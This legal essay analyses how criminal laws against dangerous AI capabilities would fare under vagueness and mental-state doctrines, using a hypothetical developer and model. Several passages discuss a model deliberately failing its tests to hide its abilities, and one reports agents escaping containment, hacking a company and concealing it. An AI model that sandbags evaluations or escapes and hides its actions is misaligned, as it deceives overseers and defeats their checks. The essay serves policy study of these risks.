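In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law mainly because it allowed arbitrary enforcement. The law required people who loitered in the street to show the police "credible and reliable" identification, and left each officer to decide what qualified. The Court said that setting minimal guidelines for law enforcement was a more important part of the vagueness doctrine than giving people actual notice of what is prohibited. This matters for AI because so few companies build the most capable models.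 If nobody could apply a capability threshold consistently, a government could prosecute a developer it disliked and spare a rival with a similar model.

The US Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015) is the most useful recent case. Federal law imposed a much longer sentence on a felon caught with a gun if he had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. The definition listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes using explosives, then added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". To apply those last words, judges had to imagine an ordinary case of each earlier crime and estimate how dangerous it was, ignoring what the defendant had actually done.

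The US Supreme Court found that judges did not know how to estimate the risk of an imagined crime or how much risk was enough. Either problem alone might have been tolerable, but together they made the clause too vague. The Court had already tried four times to make sense of the clause, and it struck it down on the fifth attempt. Three years later it struck down a similar clause in *Sessions v. Dimaya* for the same reasons.

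*Johnson* left in place the many laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to something a defendant actually did. A capability threshold is more likely to survive a vagueness challenge if the jury has to judge a real model, with test logs and a record of use, than if it has to predict what a model might become. The Court also rejected the idea that a vague law is valid because some conduct clearly falls under it. It had earlier struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would clearly be unreasonable. A prosecutor therefore could not save a vague AI threshold just by describing a model that would clearly exceed it.

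### The European and British counterpart

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishing people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them. The European Court of Human Rights reads it as also requiring offences to be clearly defined, but a law can be clear enough even if people need legal advice or earlier judgments to understand it. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling products such as vitamin C without a pharmacist's licence complained that the definition of a medicine was too vague. The court disagreed, partly because it expects people running a business to take special care in assessing the risks of their trade. A similar complaint from an AI company with a legal department would be unlikely to succeed.

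English judges apply a similar principle. In *R v Rimmington* (2005), the House of Lords heard the cases of two men accused of the old offence of causing a public nuisance. One had sent hundreds of racist letters and packages to individuals. The other had posted salt to a friend as a joke, and it leaked in a sorting office and caused an anthrax scare. The judges said that a law must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids before they act. They found that the offence met this standard as long as courts kept to its traditional definition, which requires an injury to the public in common. Letters sent to separate individuals did not meet that definition. The Lords quashed the second man's conviction because he had no reason to expect the salt to leak.

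English law also allows judgments of degree in very serious offences. In a gross negligence manslaughter case, the jury must decide whether the defendant's carelessness was bad enough to be criminal. Two doctors convicted of the offence argued that this was circular and too uncertain for Article 7, and the Court of Appeal rejected the argument in *R v Misra* (2004).

Unlike an American court, a British court cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Under the Human Rights Act it can interpret the words narrowly or declare them incompatible with the Convention, but a declaration leaves the statute in force until Parliament changes it. Larkfield's best hope in Britain would be a narrow reading that excluded Heron.

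### Viability, designer drugs and rifles

The closest precedent for a threshold that depends on expert judgment is the US Supreme Court's *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979). A Pennsylvania law required doctors to decide before an abortion whether the fetus was viable, meaning able to live outside the womb, with artificial aid if necessary. If it was viable, or if there was "sufficient reason to believe that the fetus may be viable", the doctor had to use the method that gave it the best chance of survival, unless the woman's life or health required another. A doctor who did not could face the same criminal liability as if the fetus had been a child meant to be born.

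The Court struck this down by six votes to three. It could not tell whether "may be viable" meant the same as "viable" or referred to some earlier grey area. It also could not tell whether "sufficient reason" depended on the doctor's own skill or on the view of a panel of experts. The panel standard would have been risky for a practitioner without the technology of a teaching hospital. The doctors who testified also disagreed about when a fetus is viable. One would have called a fetus viable at a 5% chance of survival, or perhaps even 2% or 3%. Two others put the figure at 10%, and a fourth thought it misleading to focus on percentages.

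Larkfield's case has much the same problems. Heron's score of 46 is lawful if the line is at 50 tasks, as the company's staff decided, and criminal if it is at 40. The university group that got Heron to 83 resembles the teaching hospital, because it had tools that Larkfield's staff did not use. A statute that does not specify whose tools and skill count has the same gap that the Court found in Pennsylvania's law.

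*Colautti* has limits as a precedent for AI, though. Pennsylvania could punish a doctor who made an honest and careful mistake about viability, which the Court said made the vagueness worse, whereas the AI bills require at least recklessness. The Court also worried that doctors would stop performing lawful abortions near the line, at a time when women had a constitutional right to abortion (the Court ended that right in 2022). But supporters of the AI bills would be pleased if developers stopped well short of the threshold.

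The Court contrasted Pennsylvania's law with others it had upheld, including one that relied on a doctor's "best clinical judgment". A legislature could take the same approach by making the developer's honest opinion decisive. This would remove most of the uncertainty, but it would let the company that profits from a low score decide what the score means.

Drug law is a more encouraging comparison for prosecutors. Chemists used to evade bans by slightly altering a prohibited molecule, so Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act in 1986. The Act covers substances "substantially similar" to those on the federal lists, as the US Supreme Court put it in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Broadly, both the chemical structure and the effect on the body must be similar, and the substance must be meant for human consumption. Legislators writing AI laws have a similar reason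 to use broad words, because a developer could train a model to stay just outside a precise list of forbidden tasks.

Chemists have no agreed way to measure how similar two structures are. A federal judge in Colorado relied partly on this in 1992 when he held the Act too vague to apply to one drug, but appeal courts have mostly upheld it. Defendants still challenge it. The *Galecki Cert. Petition* (2024) asked the Supreme Court to find the Act vague as applied to XLR-11, a synthetic cannabinoid, and argued that the lower courts were divided. The Act's survival suggests that disagreement among experts does not make a law too vague when the jury has two real things to compare. A jury can look at diagrams of two molecules and hear chemists argue about them, just as it could compare the test results of two versions of a model.

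Firearms law can cover a capability that an object has only after further work. The federal definition of a machine gun includes a weapon that "can be readily restored" to fire automatically. In 1973, a federal appeals court applied these words to a gun that needed about eight hours' work in a properly equipped machine shop. In a 2006 case about the forfeiture of an M14 rifle, another court rejected a vagueness challenge where the work would take about six hours. That court considered the time, skill, equipment and expense required, and the availability of parts.

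A court could use the same list for Heron, asking how many days the university group needed, how skilled its members were, what their tools cost and whether an ordinary criminal could have obtained them. Measuring the result is harder, though. A gunsmith who has restored a rifle can pull the trigger and see whether it keeps firing, but researchers who have improved a model's score can't be sure whether another week of work would improve it further.

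A related case concerned a defendant who had posted a 22-inch sawn-off shotgun. The law banned posting guns "capable of being concealed on the person". According to *United States v. Powell Petition and Briefs*, the appeals court asked whether "the person" meant the sender, the recipient or "an average person, male or female", and in what clothes. It found the phrase unconstitutionally vague. The Supreme Court reversed in 1975, reasoning that people would take the phrase to mean an average person dressed in a way that did not hinder concealment. A statute about ability can therefore leave some conditions unstated if common sense supplies them.

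### Why matters of degree can be clear enough

Prosecutors defending a capability threshold would begin with *Nash v. United States* (1913). Businessmen in the turpentine trade had argued that nobody could tell in advance which restraints on competition were unreasonable enough to be criminal. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes answered that the law often makes "a man's fate" depend on whether he correctly estimates a matter of degree. The Court quoted this passage with approval in *Johnson*. Laws against dangerous driving also require drivers to make this kind of estimate.

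Holmes's answer is strongest where people have experience to draw on. Drivers have seen a lot of good and bad driving, so they know roughly where the line is. Security engineers know what it takes to break into a well-defended network, and could make a fair estimate of whether Heron can do it. But nobody has comparable experience judging how close a model is to superintelligence.

The Supreme Court has also been less protective of businesses that knowingly work near a legal limit. In *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), a lorry carrying a dangerous chemical exploded in a tunnel between New Jersey and New York. The regulation required drivers to avoid tunnels "so far as practicable", which the company argued was too vague. The Court thought it fair that someone who deliberately goes very close to forbidden conduct should bear the risk of crossing the line.

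The Court gave more general reasons in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), where a shop challenged an Illinois village ordinance that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court upheld the ordinance because businesses can be expected to study the rules in advance and ask officials what they mean. A mental element also reduces vagueness, since a defendant who knew that the conduct was forbidden can hardly complain of lack of notice. Midpage's summary of *McFadden v. United States* cites a later abortion ruling, *Gonzales v. Carhart*, for the same point.

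AI developers fit this description well, since they employ lawyers and already publish their own thresholds. But the village could impose only fines, and the Court said it tolerates more vagueness when the penalties are civil. It would probably be stricter with a law that carried a 20-year sentence. *Hoffman Estates* also held that a defendant whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot argue that the law is vague for others. That rule is in tension with *Johnson*, but it would weaken the vagueness defence of a company whose model had already broken into several hospitals.

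Regulations can supply detail that a statute lacks, as the US Supreme Court noted in *Hoffman Estates*. Officials could specify the tasks, the score, the tools and the number of attempts. However, their guidance has to protect defendants as well as instruct the authorities. In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the Court considered an ordinance against loitering by gang members. Two months after the city adopted it, the police issued detailed rules that limited which officers could make arrests and set criteria for identifying gangs (UMKC School of Law, *Case for Problem 2*, an extract from the opinion). The Court still held the ordinance invalid, partly because a person arrested in breach of the rules could not have used that breach as a defence.

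The British draft has a similar weakness, because a score below the Home Secretary's official threshold would not bind the court. Parliament could fix this with a safe harbour, a rule that a developer commits no offence if it runs the prescribed test with the prescribed effort and the model scores below the limit. Larkfield could then be sure when it was committing no offence, but it would also know in advance which test Heron had to score below the limit on.

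### The phrases in the bills

The weakest phrase in the two bills is probably "could lead to" superintelligence, which the American bill uses to define the precursor characteristics that no system may have. Almost any advance in computing might eventually contribute to superintelligence, and the phrase specifies no probability or time period. As with the imagined burglary in *Johnson*, the jury would be estimating the outcome of hypothetical events, without knowing how likely superintelligence had to be.

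The definition's clarity depends on whether a court reads the six traits that follow as a complete list or as examples. If the list is complete, the prosecution need only prove one of the traits, and "could lead to" merely explains why Congress chose them. If the traits are only examples, "could lead to" also covers traits nobody has listed. In *Johnson* the Court thought that the examples made the vagueness worse, observing that "shades of red" is clear enough alone but confusing at the end of a list that includes light pink and navy blue. A drafter could avoid the problem by writing that the term "means" the six traits and nothing else.

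The summary by Sanders and Casar uses the phrase "match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks". The phrase applies to an existing system, which helps, but it leaves open which humans and which tasks count. Suppose a model takes 100 tests and beats the average adult on 90, the average professional on 60 and the best specialist on 15. Whether it matches human performance depends almost entirely on which of these groups it is compared with, and the prosecution and defence would also disagree about which 100 tests to use. After *Powell*, a court might say that "human" means an ordinary adult. That would be clear enough, but it might make many models illegal that nobody regards as superintelligent.

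The ban on systems that can "greatly accelerate" AI research is somewhat easier to defend, because it concerns a process that companies can observe. But the jury would still need a baseline. It could compare the company's progress with the previous year's, or with what its staff would achieve without AI, and the second comparison would usually show a much larger effect. The jury would also have to choose between measures such as experiments completed, staff hours saved and improvement in the resulting models. *Johnson* involved the same two uncertainties, how to measure and how much is enough, but here they concern a real system. A regulation could solve most of the problem by defining "greatly" as, say, halving the time a team needs to complete a fixed set of research tasks.

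"Material improvement", from ControlAI's British draft, is the easiest of the four to defend. It requires a comparison between two real versions of a model, much as the drug law requires a comparison between two chemicals. The draft also settles a question that Pennsylvania left open in *Colautti*, because the test is the view of "a person with relevant expertise", not the developer's own opinion. But it has no rule for when experts disagree. Read literally, it might cover an improvement that one qualified person would call meaningful and nine others would not. A British court would probably require the view of a reasonable expert and give the developer the benefit of any real doubt.

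The American criterion of getting round restrictions to hack into computers is fairly clear by comparison, because prosecutors can show a jury the computers that a model broke into.

### Models already on the market

That clarity creates a different problem because, as Reason objects, models in use today may already be over the line. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders's own announcement referred to a possible example, an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. More than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the firm to find answers for an assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. A developer whose agents had done this could hardly argue that the words about hacking were too vague to cover the attack.

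The sponsors have described their target in different ways. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's Senate office spoke of stopping "machines humans cannot control". Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* quotes a statement from the office about systems that "surpass human intelligence" or could overthrow governments. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described AI so powerful that humans can no longer control it or turn it off. A model could match human performance on most tasks and still be easy to turn off, so the summary's "match or exceed" covers many more systems than Casar's description. A court would apply the text of the law, not these remarks, but if the sponsors describe the line in several ways, a developer can plausibly say that it is hard to find.

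In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) supports a federal AI agency and is open to a pause of several years, but thinks the bill goes too far.

A law can be broad without being vague. If Congress plainly banned every model now on sale, developers would know what was illegal. They could still challenge the ban on other grounds, such as that it restricts speech, since some American courts have treated computer code as expression. In *Grayned*, the Supreme Court treated this kind of objection, called overbreadth, as separate from vagueness, and it can arise even when a law is precise.

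A broad offence makes arbitrary enforcement more likely. If every leading developer is in breach on the first day, prosecutors have to choose whom to charge without guidance from the statute. Congress could reduce this problem by giving companies time to remove the forbidden abilities or withdraw their models. It could also set the threshold at the level of the best models on sale when the law takes effect, so that only more capable ones would be illegal.

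### Publishing the test or keeping it secret

A threshold is much clearer if officials publish the test for it. Larkfield could run the same 100 tasks as the inspectors and know its score before release. But it could also train Heron to fail those tasks, or delete only the knowledge they require, and leave the rest of its hacking ability intact. Publishing the drink-drive limit does not create this problem, because drivers can get under it only by having less alcohol in their blood.

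A secret test is harder to game, but developers cannot know from it where the line is. The US government's 2026 evaluation framework for AI models is unpublished, but it carries no criminal penalty, so nobody risks prison for crossing a line they could not read. If Congress made it a crime to release a model that failed the framework's tests, a developer would have a very strong vagueness defence. Federal law also generally prevents agencies from enforcing unpublished rules against people who had no actual notice of them. An agency could get round this by showing the test to developers in confidence, but then they could train their models to pass it.

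The solution is to define the crime publicly but keep the test tasks secret, just as drivers are entitled to know the speed limit but not where police will check their speed. A statute could state what ability it forbids, how difficult the tasks will be, how much time and money the testers may spend and what score counts as a pass. Inspectors could write new tasks for each model and publish the old ones afterwards, so that developers could practise on realistic examples and outside experts could check that the difficulty had not changed. The British draft allows secret tests, but its public definition of a material improvement is too loose for a developer to know what score would be safe.

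A legislature can also punish developers for evading a test rather than for failing it. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a US Senate bill, S. 2938, that would set up a government testing programme with classified evaluations and blind tests. Anyone who deployed an advanced AI system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. A company can easily tell whether it has submitted its model for testing, even if it never sees the questions. The programme would report its results to the developer, so a government that wanted to ban a model could order the company to withdraw it and prosecute only if the company refused.

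## Court rulings on knowledge: what a developer must have known

A developer can accept that a capability threshold is clear and still say it did not know its model had crossed it. Larkfield's imaginary statute makes it a crime to release a model that can break into well-defended networks, but does not specify what the company must have known. American courts have decided what defendants must have known under gun and drug laws that also left this out, and there too the fact that makes the conduct illegal can be invisible from outside.

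### Facts hidden inside a product

Police and federal agents searching Harold Staples's home found an AR-15, a rifle that normally fires one shot per trigger pull. Somebody had filed away a metal stop inside it and added parts from the military M-16. When agents tested the rifle, it fired more than one shot per pull, which made it legally a machine gun. Possessing an unregistered one carried up to ten years in prison. Staples testified that the rifle had never fired automatically while he had it. The trial judge refused to tell the jury that the prosecution had to prove he knew it could fire automatically, and the jury convicted him.

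In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court reversed a conviction for possessing an unregistered machine gun. The statute did not mention knowledge, but the Court presumed that Congress wanted prosecutors to prove it. They had to show that Staples knew about the features that made his rifle a machine gun, but not that he knew the law required him to register it. The Court noted that such a gun may show no outward sign that it can fire automatically. It also doubted that Congress would, without saying so, mean to imprison a car owner whose exhaust emissions rose above the legal limit between inspections.

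Heron resembles the rifle because its customers could not see the ability that the university group later found. If a court read Larkfield's statute as the Supreme Court read the gun law, the prosecution would have to prove that someone at the company knew Heron could break into well-defended networks.

The Court limited its protection of rifle owners by distinguishing rifles from hand grenades, whose owners should expect strict regulation, and from narcotics, whose sellers need only know that they are selling drugs. A prosecutor would compare an advanced AI model to a grenade. The defence would reply that millions of people use such models for ordinary work, and that the Court protected rifle owners because even a dangerous object can be commonplace and lawful. The defence's argument seems right for a general-purpose model, but weaker for one that a company trained specially for hacking.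 In a Justice Department memorandum, *Application of Staples v. United States*, Keeney (1996) told federal prosecutors that appeal courts had already split over whether the ruling covered every weapon in the same Act.

The Court also treated the ten-year sentence as a reason to require knowledge, and the American AI bill provides for up to 20 years. But the presumption that knowledge is required applies only when a statute doesn't specify a mental state. If Congress writes that recklessness is enough, as the bill reportedly does, courts will apply that standard.

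The presumption also covers facts about the defendant. Hamid Rehaif came to the US on a student visa, lost his place at university and later fired guns at a shooting range. Federal law forbids people who are in the country unlawfully to possess guns, and the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew he was there unlawfully. Justia's summary, *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), explains that possessing a gun can be innocent and that the defendant's status makes it criminal. Selling software is likewise innocent unless the model's ability makes it criminal.

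This rule changes little for most defendants, because people usually know their own immigration status or criminal record. A developer knows much less about a new model before testing it, so a knowledge requirement protects companies that don't test and gives them a reason to avoid testing.

The same Court's decision in *McFadden*, a designer-drug case, gives prosecutors two ways to prove knowledge. Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", powders with effects like cocaine's, to a video store in Virginia. The Court held that prosecutors could show he knew the powder was a controlled drug, even if he could not name it. They could instead show he knew the powder's relevant features, even if he had never heard of the law that banned it.

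In Larkfield's case, an executive's message that "Heron is over the legal line" could be enough to prove knowledge, even if the executive had never seen a test result. Proof that engineers watched Heron break into a hardened network could also be enough, even if none of them had read the statute. Staff who sincerely trust the score of 46 have a defence if they are wrong about what Heron can do, but probably not if they know what it can do and are wrong only about what "well-defended" means in the statute. Chief Justice John Roberts worried about this distinction in *McFadden*. He asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, was a controlled drug (it is hydrocodone), to show that people can know what a substance is without knowing its legal status.

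Juries can also infer knowledge from a defendant's behaviour. McFadden often labelled his products "not for human consumption" or listed banned drugs that they did not contain. A press release assuring customers that Heron was below the criminal threshold could similarly suggest knowledge if the engineers privately doubted it.

### Deliberately not finding out

The leading American case on wilful blindness concerns a deep fryer with a cool outer surface, on which the French company SEB held a US patent. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything but its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. The lawyer found no problem, and Pentalpha began selling its fryers to an American company.

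In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that Pentalpha was liable only if it knew its customers were infringing a patent, but that wilful blindness counted as knowledge. A defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha had copied SEB's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him the design was copied. The Court could think of no reason for withholding this except to create an excuse for later. The case was civil, but the Court took the test from criminal law.

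Suppose Larkfield's manager cancels the last week of testing after the engineer warns that it would probably take Heron past 50. Cancelling is a deliberate action, but the prosecution would still have to prove that the manager believed the engineer and wanted to avoid learning the result. An email reading "better not to know" would be strong evidence of both, whereas one about the launch date would leave room for doubt.

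A cap on the testing budget is harder to punish if Larkfield sets it before testing starts, because nobody may yet have reason to think that Heron is above the threshold. The cap would look worse if the company's previous model had scored 49, everyone expected Heron to score higher, and managers then halved the budget.

A manager who reads the warning and does nothing might escape a charge that requires knowledge. In the fryer case, the Supreme Court rejected the appeal court's standard of "deliberate indifference to a known risk", partly because it required no active effort to avoid the truth. Some of the lower-court rulings the Supreme Court cited required less. One treated ignorance as deliberate when a defendant had strong grounds for suspicion and intentionally failed to investigate. A prosecutor could rely on that ruling, but recklessness would be the safer charge.

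Larkfield would come closest to Pentalpha's conduct if it hired an outside laboratory to test Heron and hid from it which tools had worked best in Larkfield's own trials. A reassuring report from the laboratory would then protect Larkfield no better than the lawyer's letter protected Pentalpha.

Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not extend a statute by analogy. He noted that people can see a high probability that something is true and still conclude it is false. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, has an exception for a defendant who actually believes the fact does not exist. Larkfield's manager could use this exception by persuading the jury that the engineer had a record of false alarms.

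### Recklessness in America, England and the British draft

In American law, a defendant is reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustified risk and go ahead anyway. Recklessness is easier to prove than wilful blindness. If Larkfield's manager thought there was a one-in-five chance that Heron was over the capability threshold, that would hardly be the "high probability" that wilful blindness requires, but a jury could well call it substantial. The jury would then ask whether saving a week of testing justified taking the risk.

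English law once went further, and under *R v Caldwell* defendants could be reckless if they gave no thought to an obvious risk. The House of Lords abandoned that rule in 2003, in the case of two boys aged 11 and 12 who set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left them to burn out. The fire spread and caused more than £1 million of damage. According to the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, the judges thought it neither moral nor just to convict someone, least of all a child, because another person would have seen the danger. Under the test quoted in e-lawresources' *R v G & R*, defendants are reckless only if they are aware of a risk and it is unreasonable to take it in the circumstances known to them.

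The English test does not require the risk to be substantial, so the manager's one-in-five estimate would clearly be enough if ending the tests was unreasonable. Australian federal law resembles the American rule in requiring awareness of a substantial risk, according to a definition quoted in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in Australia and other common law jurisdictions*. In all three systems, a manager who never considered the possibility is not reckless.

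ControlAI's draft would partly restore the *Caldwell* approach, because a court could convict a developer who never thought about the risk. It is fairer than *Caldwell* because the court would compare the developer with a reasonable person who had the same knowledge and resources, so it could not judge a five-person start-up by what a large laboratory would have noticed.

That comparison also creates a loophole. The less a developer has learned about its model, the less the reasonable person is assumed to know, and the more reasonable it may seem to carry on. The draft partly closes this loophole by requiring courts to consider whether the risk was foreseeable from information "available to the person". That would include test logs that nobody at Larkfield read, but probably not the results of tests that nobody ran.

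Recklessness is difficult to prove against a company. According to Just Security, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives had known about the design flaw, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver and found no basis for charging the company or its engineers.

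Just Security contrasts these cases with the case of Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose dogs killed a neighbour. People had repeatedly warned her about these particular dogs, and there had been about 30 earlier incidents. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, although the courts then argued for years over the mental element. The engineer's prediction about Heron is closer to those warnings than a general statement that advanced models can be dangerous would be.

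### Executives and divided knowledge

Under some American laws, an executive can be convicted of an offence without having known of the violation. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, when inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. He had left sanitation to subordinates. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the food safety law places a duty on managers with the authority to prevent or correct a violation. The year before that inspection, officials had written to Park about similar conditions in Philadelphia. The prosecution could use the letter to show that he had reason not to rely on his subordinates for sanitation.

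On the same principle, Larkfield's chief executive could be guilty without having seen Heron's score, because a chief executive can order better tests or postpone a release. Under Park, a defendant can argue that he was powerless to prevent the violation. The chief executive might say that no technique then available would have revealed Heron's ability, and the prosecution would answer that Larkfield did not have to release Heron at all. On that view, the executive would risk conviction with every release. The Court accepted a similar risk for food, allowing Congress to place it on people who are otherwise innocent but stand "in responsible relation to a public danger".

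But Park's punishment was a fine of $50 on each of five counts. In *Staples*, the Court linked convictions without a guilty mind to light penalties of this kind. American courts have occasionally allowed short prison terms, though. In 2016, a federal appeals court upheld sentences of three months, far short of 20 years, for two egg company executives who had not known that their eggs were contaminated before a salmonella outbreak.

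A company can also have all the relevant facts without any one person having them. Suppose one Larkfield engineer knows that a dropped connection caused ten of Heron's failures, another has seen Heron solve six of those ten tasks in practice, and a manager knows only the official score of 46. Together, these facts suggest a score of at least 52, above Larkfield's own threshold.

Courts disagree about whether they may combine what separate employees knew and treat it as the company's knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals that a customer made by cashing several cheques at once. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew, and the appeals court approved. Other American courts have resisted this approach. In a 2010 civil fraud case, the federal appeals court in Washington,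 D.C. objected that it could allow a finding of guilty intent based on combined pieces of innocent knowledge.

English courts have generally refused to add up several people's states of mind in this way. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing 193 people, the manslaughter case against its operator collapsed, partly because the prosecution could not show that any one senior person was guilty. Parliament later created an offence of corporate manslaughter based on how a company organised its activities.

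If courts could combine what different employees knew, a developer could not protect itself by keeping its testers and managers apart. But a company whose staff simply had not yet shared their findings could also be convicted. A more direct solution would be to require developers to send all failed runs and dissenting estimates to one named person before release. That person would then have the facts, so the prosecution would not need to combine different employees' knowledge.

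### When the model hid its own ability

If Heron deliberately failed its tests and nobody at Larkfield suspected it, the simplest answer is that Larkfield committed no crime, because nobody there intended to get a false score. *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* describes intention as a central condition for legal responsibility.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch (2019) use the term "Hard AI Crimes" for cases in which a machine does what would normally be a crime and no identifiable person is culpable. They find a coherent argument for punishing the AI itself but reject doing so because it would require radical legal changes. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, possibly with wider civil liability.

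Larkfield built Heron, chose the training methods and profits from the release, whereas the car owner in *Staples* merely drove a car. These are good reasons to make Larkfield pay for any damage, but not to convict it, because they do not show that anybody there had a guilty mind.

A prosecutor might instead argue that any developer who relies on a low score is knowingly taking a risk, because researchers have widely publicised model sandbagging. This argument is much stronger when the developer had a warning about the model itself, for example if Heron's score fell whenever its instructions mentioned a safety test. Every developer knows that models sometimes hide their abilities, so if general awareness were enough, every release would be reckless however carefully the company had tested.

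A similar problem arises in contracts. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes a proposal by four American attorneys, Irvin, Pryor, Chang and Wiley, in the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology*. A developer would promise its customers that it had done nothing that "induces, enables or permits" sandbagging, and that it was not aware of its model doing this or being capable of it. The firm objects that building any advanced model enables sandbagging, so the developer could not truthfully make the first promise. The parties can still usefully agree on who pays if the model turns out to be deceptive, even when neither could have known, but the need to assign a loss to someone is not enough to justify a criminal conviction.

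The attorneys' proposal also includes a more practical promise to maintain reasonable safeguards, such as inspecting logs, monitoring behaviour, adversarial testing and reporting concerns to managers. A legislature could base an offence on this promise, punishing developers that skip the checks competent testers use.

*Operational Agency* (2026), a legal article on tracing blame for what AI systems do, supports a comparable standard. It would require a "reasonable AI developer" to have the skill of a prudent expert and to act on warning signs from its own systems. The article compares such a developer with a tugboat operator. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court found tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few other tug owners supplied radios, but the court held that a whole industry can be careless. *Operational Agency*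 considers a developer that ignores warning signs even more blameworthy than the tug owners, because the developer already has the information that the tugs lacked.

A duty to read monitoring alerts would cover a case that the rules on knowledge miss. Suppose Larkfield's monitoring software flags a passage in Heron's working notes about failing on purpose, and no employee opens the alert. Nobody knew about the passage, so there is no knowledge to attribute to the company. But Larkfield would still have broken the duty.

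If the offence is skipping a required check, Larkfield could run every check and still lawfully release a dangerous model. Gilbert + Tobin points out that training against sandbagging may remove the behaviour or teach the model to hide it better, and that both outcomes can look the same in tests. Carelessness is also usually a matter for civil courts. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, gives a qualified defence of applying the civil law of negligence to the most advanced models. A legislature that wanted a criminal penalty could make it a fine for omitting a listed check.

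Even so, this is the most workable of the three approaches, because a court can find out from Larkfield's records whether it ran a check, without deciding what Heron was capable of or whether Heron failed on purpose.

### Larkfield under each standard

The results below assume the jury accepts that Heron was over the threshold on the day of release. Under strict liability, the prosecution does not have to prove any mental element about that fact.

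| What caused the score of 46 | Knowledge, including wilful blindness | Recklessness in ordinary US or English law | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software bug that nobody noticed | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
| A manager ended testing after the engineer's warning | Guilty only if the manager thought Heron was very probably over the line and stopped to avoid finding out | Guilty if the manager saw the risk and had no good reason to take it | Guilty |
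| Staff fitted a password lock to hide Heron's ability | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Heron hid its ability and left no warning signs | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Heron hid its ability, but staff saw signs of this in its notes | Guilty if they realised what Heron could do, or thought it very probable and avoided checking | Guilty if they recognised the risk and released Heron without good reason | Guilty |

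Strict liability removes the advantage of not looking, but it treats the company with the unnoticed bug the same as the one with the password lock. Canadian courts allow a compromise for many regulatory offences. The prosecution must prove the act, and the defendant can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable care. Under that rule, a company that Heron had fooled could be acquitted if it had run the proper checks. The manager who ignored the engineer would find it much harder to prove reasonable care.

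Once the university group publishes its score of 83, Larkfield can no longer easily claim not to know what Heron can do. If the statute covers continued sales as well as the first release, Larkfield could be innocent for four months and guilty in the fifth. ControlAI's draft would treat each day of a continuing offence as a new offence. Larkfield can switch Heron off at that point if it runs the model on its own servers, but if customers have downloaded it, the company can only stop distributing it and cannot recall the copies.

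## Economic theory: when a developer gains by testing less

A law that punishes only developers that knew or suspected what their model could do gives developers a reason not to find out. Economists and legal scholars have studied the same problem among makers of chemicals and other risky products. A small calculation with invented numbers applies their reasoning to Larkfield and Heron.

### Larkfield's calculation

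Suppose that releasing Heron is worth 100 to Larkfield, in any unit of money. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 0.3 chance that Heron is above the capability threshold. The penalty for releasing such a model is 500. The chance of conviction is 0.4 if Larkfield knew that Heron was above the threshold but only 0.05 if it did not, because the prosecution would have no incriminating test result to show the jury.

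A full test costs 2 and always gives the right answer. If Heron turns out to be above the threshold, Larkfield will withhold it, since a release would earn 100 but carry an expected penalty of 0.4 × 500 = 200. Testing is therefore worth

0.7 × 100 − 2 = 68.

If Larkfield releases Heron untested, it always earns 100 and pays the penalty only if Heron is over the line and a court convicts:

100 − 0.3 × 0.05 × 500 = 92.5.

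Larkfield gains 24.5 by not testing. The price of the test accounts for only 2 of this, so making tests cheaper would hardly change its incentive. Most of the gain comes from avoiding the risk of having to withhold a model that would have earned 100.

Larkfield also gains more by not testing when Heron is more likely to be over the line. If that probability is *q*, the gain is 2 + 75*q*, which is 2.75 when *q* is 0.01 and 47 when *q* is 0.6. The developers most likely to have a dangerous model therefore lose the most by testing it.

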